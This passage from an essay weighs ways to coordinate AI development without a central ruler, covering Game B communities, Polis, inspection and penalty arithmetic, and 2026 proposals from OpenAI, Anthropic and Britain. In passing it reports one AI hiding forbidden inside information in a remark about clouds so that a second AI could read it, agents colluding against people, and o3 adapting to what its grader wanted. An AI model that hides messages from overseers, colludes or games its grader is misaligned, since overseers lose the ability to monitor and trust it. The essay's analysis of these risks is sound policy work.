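Competition may also destroy the abilities Stein wants to protect. Rutt told him that if an AI tutor greatly improved a child's chance of getting into Princeton, ambitious parents everywhere would sign up. Princeton has limited places, so once every applicant had such a tutor, most would have no better chance than before, and all would have had less teaching from humans. Rutt knew a programmer who thought AI made him 30 times faster, and he told anyone still programming without it to learn welding. Parents and workers could agree to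 keep some things human, but only if they trusted each other not to cheat. A coordinator could enforce the limits Stein is asking for.

How well this reply works depends on who writes the rules. If the skippers set the quota and can change it, the enforcer carries out their decision, and they would still get practice by having to argue about it. A treaty enforcer could work like this. Alexander's Gardener would decide for itself which competitions to stop, so it might give the skippers the sea they wanted without giving them any more say. Temple might add that people who hold back only because a machine makes them haven't matured. But habits can begin with compulsion, and people who no longer have to work every hour to keep up with their rivals would have more time for public life.

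In the hardest case, people give up their say willingly. A town could ask the coordinator about every difficult decision and get a better answer than its own each time. Each request might be sensible, but after a few generations the citizens would be deciding whether to take back control with very little experience of using it. The coordinator could refuse to answer, as a good teacher sometimes does, but that would overrule the town's free choice.

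## Coordination without a single ruler

Schmachtenberger would rather help that town make better decisions for itself than give it a better adviser to obey. The "third attractor" he hopes for must coordinate the whole world well enough to prevent catastrophe, with enough checks on power to prevent tyranny. In a discussion with Hagens, he rejects a central AI because it lacks those checks. He also rejects AI that serves today's markets, because it doesn't provide the coordination needed to prevent catastrophe.

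He wants a new system of collective decision-making, wiser than democracy or markets, that uses AI much as democracy used the printing press. He says people founding a democracy today wouldn't copy the one of 1776. They might let citizens vote from home or replace voting altogether, use cryptography to show where information came from, and have AI combine what many people know. He also thinks wisdom comes more easily to small groups whose members know each other well, and he asks whether limited computing tools, rather than general AI, could help larger groups keep some of it.

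Nobody has yet turned this list of requirements into a design. Benjamin Life, quoted by P2P Foundation, describes the third attractor as an "antifragile, participatory civilization", one that grows stronger under stress and spreads ability and wisdom widely. This vision is attractive, but it doesn't specify who may inspect a laboratory. On his podcast episode with Rutt, Schmachtenberger said the changes would have to reach separate nation states and private balance sheets, because both let one group gain at another's expense. Rutt called the plan hopeful but still very rough, and compared the task to changing an aircraft's engine in flight.

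### Communities of 150 people

Rutt and Hall have made more concrete proposals for Game B. In *A Journey to GameB* (2020), Rutt suggests starting with communities, or "proto-Bs", of up to about 150 people, roughly the number one person can keep up real relationships with. Each has a "membrane", a boundary with rules that newcomers accept when they join. The communities share a small core of principles, differ as much as they like on everything else, and link up to trade and learn from each other. If one adopts bad rules, its members can leave and the others needn't copy them.

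Hall's idea of "civium" addresses the lower productivity of small places. Output per person rises by roughly a tenth each time a city's population doubles. If that pattern extended to villages, which is doubtful, someone in a city of ten million would produce about five times as much as someone in a village of 150. Hall thinks cities have this advantage because they bring minds together, and that good digital connections could do the same for people in villages. That may work for programmers, but a chip factory still needs thousands of people in one place.

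The original Game B group broke up before it built any such communities. The hosts of the Future Thinkers podcast set out to create a "smart village" in British Columbia, but no Game B settlement has yet lasted long enough or grown large enough to show whether the model can outcompete an ordinary town.

The Hutterites, a Christian group who own their property in common, have tried something similar for much longer. About 400 settled in colonies in Dakota Territory in the 1870s, and some 50,000 now live in several hundred colonies on the North American plains. When a colony reaches about 150 people, it usually splits in two. So small cooperative communities can compete with the farms around them. But the Hutterites grew by having large families, not by attracting outsiders as Game B hopes to, and a strict shared faith holds them together. They can also be pacifists because other people defend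 the countries they live in. When the United States imprisoned some of their young men for refusing military service in the First World War, nearly all the colonies moved to Canada.

Schmachtenberger sees the same weakness in earlier cultures. He says some may have lived in better balance with their surroundings and planned seven generations ahead, but they were bound to lose wars against neighbours with better weapons and larger populations. He doesn't think withdrawing from the world is an answer either, because, as he says in the conversation with Hagens, people who have profound experiences in nature and then drop out have no effect on where the world is heading.

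His own answer to being outcompeted is an agreement to slow down. Enough of the people in the AI race would have to see that their focus on the opportunities had misled them, and together stop racing. He says it isn't obvious that this will happen, and that without it humanity may be near its end. The third attractor therefore has the same problem as the coordinating superintelligence. People would have to build it during the race and trust each other before the institutions meant to create trust existed.

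### How a crowd finds terms

Some people outside the movement have worked on similar designs. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, and Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, argue in their book *Plurality* (2024) for technology that helps people cooperate across their differences. In a talk reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, Weyl said superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of religions, democracies and corporations, which can do things no individual can. He thinks digital systems become dangerous when engineers separate them from people, because the systems then lose the feedback that would keep them stable.

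One of Weyl's examples is Polis, software that Taiwan has used for public consultations. People submit short statements and vote on each other's. The software then groups people who vote alike and searches for statements that every group supports. Suppose one group has 60 people and another has 40. One statement has the support of 90% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller, while another has 55% of each. The first would win a simple majority vote by 58 to 55. Polis can instead multiply the groups' levels of support, which puts the second ahead by 0.30 to 0.09.

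Showing people the result can matter as much as calculating it. Weyl stresses "common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. Ten skippers might all want a fishing limit while each believes the other nine would vote against it. A public tally would correct that mistake, which may be most of the solution to some coordination traps.

Finding common ground wasn't enough in Taiwan's best-known case, because the state still had to enforce the rules. In 2015 the government used Polis to help decide how to regulate Uber, and people who disagreed about the company found common ground on matters such as insurance and licensing. But Uber kept operating outside the rules until the government sharply raised its fines. The company suspended its service in February 2017 and returned two months later, working with licensed car-hire firms. The people who run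 a Polis consultation also have to choose the question and decide whether the answer counts, which gives them power that others might want to capture.

### AIs that keep each other in check

The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter from a book on voluntary cooperation, argues for having many AIs that cooperate with people and restrain each other. Its model is the United States Constitution, whose framers cared less about finding an ideal ruler than about avoiding tyranny. They limited officials' powers, set institutions against each other and accepted that this would make government slower.

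The Foresight Institute adds that trying to build a singleton could provoke a nuclear first strike even if superintelligence is impossible, because a rival would only need to believe it was possible.

The proposal also uses something AI agents can do that people can't, which is to let others read their code. Suppose A and B from the two-player game each hand the decision to an agent, and each agent holds back only if it can verify that the other will too. A cheat then gives itself away before the game begins. If B's agent plans to race and A's agent notices, A races as well and B gets 1 instead of 4. If A's agent notices with probability *q*, B can expect

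4 − 3*q*

from cheating, compared with 3 from complying. Complying is better whenever *q* is above one third, and nobody has to punish anyone afterwards.

But a state could show its rival one agent and let another run its datacentres. Today's AI models are also not short programs that anyone can prove things about. And agents that are good at making binding promises to each other might cooperate against people. The Foresight Institute describes an experiment in which one AI, forbidden to disclose inside information about Microsoft, conveyed it to a second AI by hiding it in a remark about clouds on the horizon.

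Coordination without a ruler also requires that no member become too large. As long as each is small compared with all the others together, it needs their cooperation and has reason to keep the rules. A member that grew nearly as large as the rest of the world combined could take what it wanted. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that also draws on the institute's work, accepts that a world of many AIs might face constant takeover attempts and remain stuck in multipolar traps. It suggests that personal AI assistants might weaken these traps by making agreements easier to find, negotiate and enforce. That would help people who want to agree, but it is less clear what would stop a company that was growing much faster than everyone else and did not want an agreement.

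### Who detects and who punishes

The condition from the treaty game applies to these designs as much as to a superintelligence. The chance of detection, *q*, times the penalty, *F*, must exceed the gain from cheating, which was 1 in that game.

Rutt brought up the work of Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources. One of her cases shows how well they can do this without a ruler. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who drew lots for fishing spots at the start of the season. Each boat moved along one spot every day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. Anyone who took a good spot out of turn would meet the boat assigned to it, whose owner had every reason to object. Cheating was therefore almost always detected without extra effort, and the other fishers supported the one who had been cheated.

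Hidden AI training is harder to detect than a boat, but several inspectors can look for it. Suppose each works independently and has only a 5% chance of finding a secret project.

| Inspectors | Chance that at least one finds it | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20 |
| 5 | 23% | 4.4 |
| 10 | 40% | 2.5 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.6 |

Mutual inspection therefore raises *q* a great deal, even if no single inspector is powerful or very good. Punishment is harder to share. Suppose a cheat has ten trading partners, each of which can impose a loss of 0.3 by cutting off trade. Together they can impose a penalty of 3, which with a 40% chance of detection is just enough to deter cheating. But each partner also loses something by cutting off trade, so each would prefer to leave it to the others. If just two of them hold back, the penalty falls to 2.4, which is too small to deter cheating.

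The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons divides enforcement in this way. An international agency inspects, the UN Security Council can respond to violations, and individual states impose most of the sanctions. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, and more than sixty years later only nine do. Other things helped, including American promises to defend allies, but this is a considerable success for a world without a ruler. Enforcement can still fail when a country is willing to bear any penalty that others will impose, as North Korea was. Inspectors found in 1992 that it had probably made more plutonium than it had declared, and it still tested a bomb in 2006.

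One such failure in sixty years may be tolerable with nuclear weapons, but not with a technology that lets a single defector destroy everyone. Penalties don't deter people who expect to die in their own attack. A community of 150 might notice a member building a dangerous laboratory sooner than a distant police force would. But eight billion people would make more than 50 million such communities, and a disaster could happen if just one of them didn't notice or didn't care. The network would need the right to inspect any community, even if that community's own rules forbade it. For the most dangerous technologies, then, the third attractor would need much the same intrusive powers as the coordinator its supporters reject.

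It could still hold them differently. One safeguard is to make the authority expire unless the members renew it. Suppose nine members oversee a joint inspectorate. A corrupt inspectorate could survive with only four supporters if abolishing it took six votes, but it would need six supporters if it had to win six votes for renewal every two years. The drawback is that four members who plan to cheat could then let the inspections lapse. The members must also keep the practical means of ending the authority, such as control over its money and computers, because otherwise it could ignore a vote to dismiss it.

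Agreements can also make cheating less tempting. The hardest cheater to deter is one who expects to win permanently and so never face a penalty. If everyone advances in small, visible steps, a cheater who gets one step ahead gains only a little, and the others have time to respond. This requires inspections that are frequent relative to the pace of AI progress, since an annual inspection is of little use if a cheater can gain a decisive lead in six months.

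### Whether this would be a singleton after all

A third attractor that could do all this might be a singleton. Bostrom explicitly includes arrangements without a ruler, such as a self-enforcing moral code that spreads if monitoring and enforcement are feasible enough. He also counts a world whose cultures have all come to share the same basic values. A singleton can contain a wide variety of independent groups pursuing their own goals, and its inhabitants or their elected representatives can decide what it does. All singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, which is the ability Schmachtenberger wants.

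The charge doesn't follow quite that easily, because solving a global coordination problem doesn't always create a singleton, even though all singletons can solve such problems. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer without creating a supreme power. But the third attractor has a much larger task. It must deal with dangers from technologies nobody has invented yet and prevent any group from bringing back the old rivalry. That comes very close to the power to stop any threat to its own supremacy, which is part of Bostrom's definition of a singleton. Without this power, the arrangement would last only until somebody saw an advantage in breaking it.

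Schmachtenberger can accept the label and keep his main objection, which was to a single point that can fail or be captured. A network of many inspectors, with an authority that expires, has no such point, or at least fewer. Its citizens would also keep practising self-government, which would help them notice and correct mistakes. But if he accepts a singleton made of people and institutions, he can't consistently object to singletons as such. His case against one that includes a superintelligence has to rest on how it distributes power and whether people can take that power back.

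Having no ruler doesn't guarantee freedom either. For centuries, many Chinese families bound their daughters' feet even though no government required it, because a family that stopped alone might leave its daughter unable to marry. The political scientist Gerry Mackie attributes the end of the custom largely to associations whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women whose feet were bound. Reformers also pointed out that the rest of the world did not bind feet. A harmful norm that covered the whole world would be harder to end, because reformers would have no such example to point to. Bostrom's warning about putting all the eggs in one basket therefore applies to a worldwide culture as well as a worldwide government, and Rutt's communities would have to differ in ways that mattered.

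### Three attempts at agreement

In late 2026, AI companies and a government proposed limits that can serve as tests of coordination without a ruler. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who co-wrote it, had once said that many AIs would probably restrain the occasional bad actor. The Foresight Institute quotes that remark with approval. OpenAI still says competition helps prevent a concentration of power, but no longer relies on it alone.

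The proposal has two principles: there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and developers should have to show that sufficient safeguards are in place before they pass each threshold. Downes (2026) quotes both in full in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary with the same title as the proposal, and thinks they are a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if a company without the safeguards does stop. But neither principle provides for an inspector or a penalty, so a rival would have to trust the company's claim that it had stopped.

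It is also unclear who would be bound. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that OpenAI's leaders want companies to agree on limits. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, describes a related proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, under which companies could adopt common limits individually. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. If the promises are separate, a company that breaks its own wrongs no one in particular, and *F* is little more than embarrassment.

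Pachocki suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's prediction of the next word fragment is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. Perplexity is useful for verification because it is a single number. The Foresight Institute describes encrypted tests that would let outside evaluators learn a model's results without seeing the model, though it considers them currently too expensive for large-scale use.

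Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own record on this measure and offering to collaborate on shared ones. But he thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It describes a model after its first stage of training, on text, and misses everything the model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. A company could stop at the limit and still keep making its model more capable. Such a limit might therefore push companies toward more reinforcement learning, during which OpenAI's o3 became more responsive to whatever it believed its grader wanted. Companies might all keep the agreement but move their race to a stage of training that makes models harder to trust.

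According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and track figures such as the share of Anthropic's AI research done by AI. This is close to the mutual inspection that raises *q*, although the evaluators would report violations rather than stop them.

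METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some evidence about how such inspections go. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose the removal, so readers at least know that something is missing. Anthropic's reason may be sincere, and it shows how a race can weaken the inspections meant to restrain it. Twenty inspectors could tell the public, or a suspicious rival, little more than one could if the company removed the same evidence from every report.

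Unlike companies, governments can in principle punish. On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the British Prime Minister's Office, announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Its four guardrails are that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check how developers manage the risks, and that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards for discussion and is offering its expertise to other countries. An inspector that many countries trusted would be a real gain.

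The announcement names no penalty for a country or company that breaks the compact, and nobody to impose one. It does mention a British cybersecurity bill that would require providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and impose tougher fines on those who cut corners. Britain can write *F* into law within its borders, but for the compact it can only ask the others to agree.

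The G20 countries could still create a penalty without creating a world government. They could allow only companies that passed inspection to sell AI in their markets or buy advanced chips there. Because these countries produce about 85% of the world's output, a company that cheated would have much to lose. Many governments would share the enforcement, and any of them could withdraw. But the leading developers are in the United States and China, both G20 members, and each country would have to be willing to penalize companies it relies on to keep up with the other.
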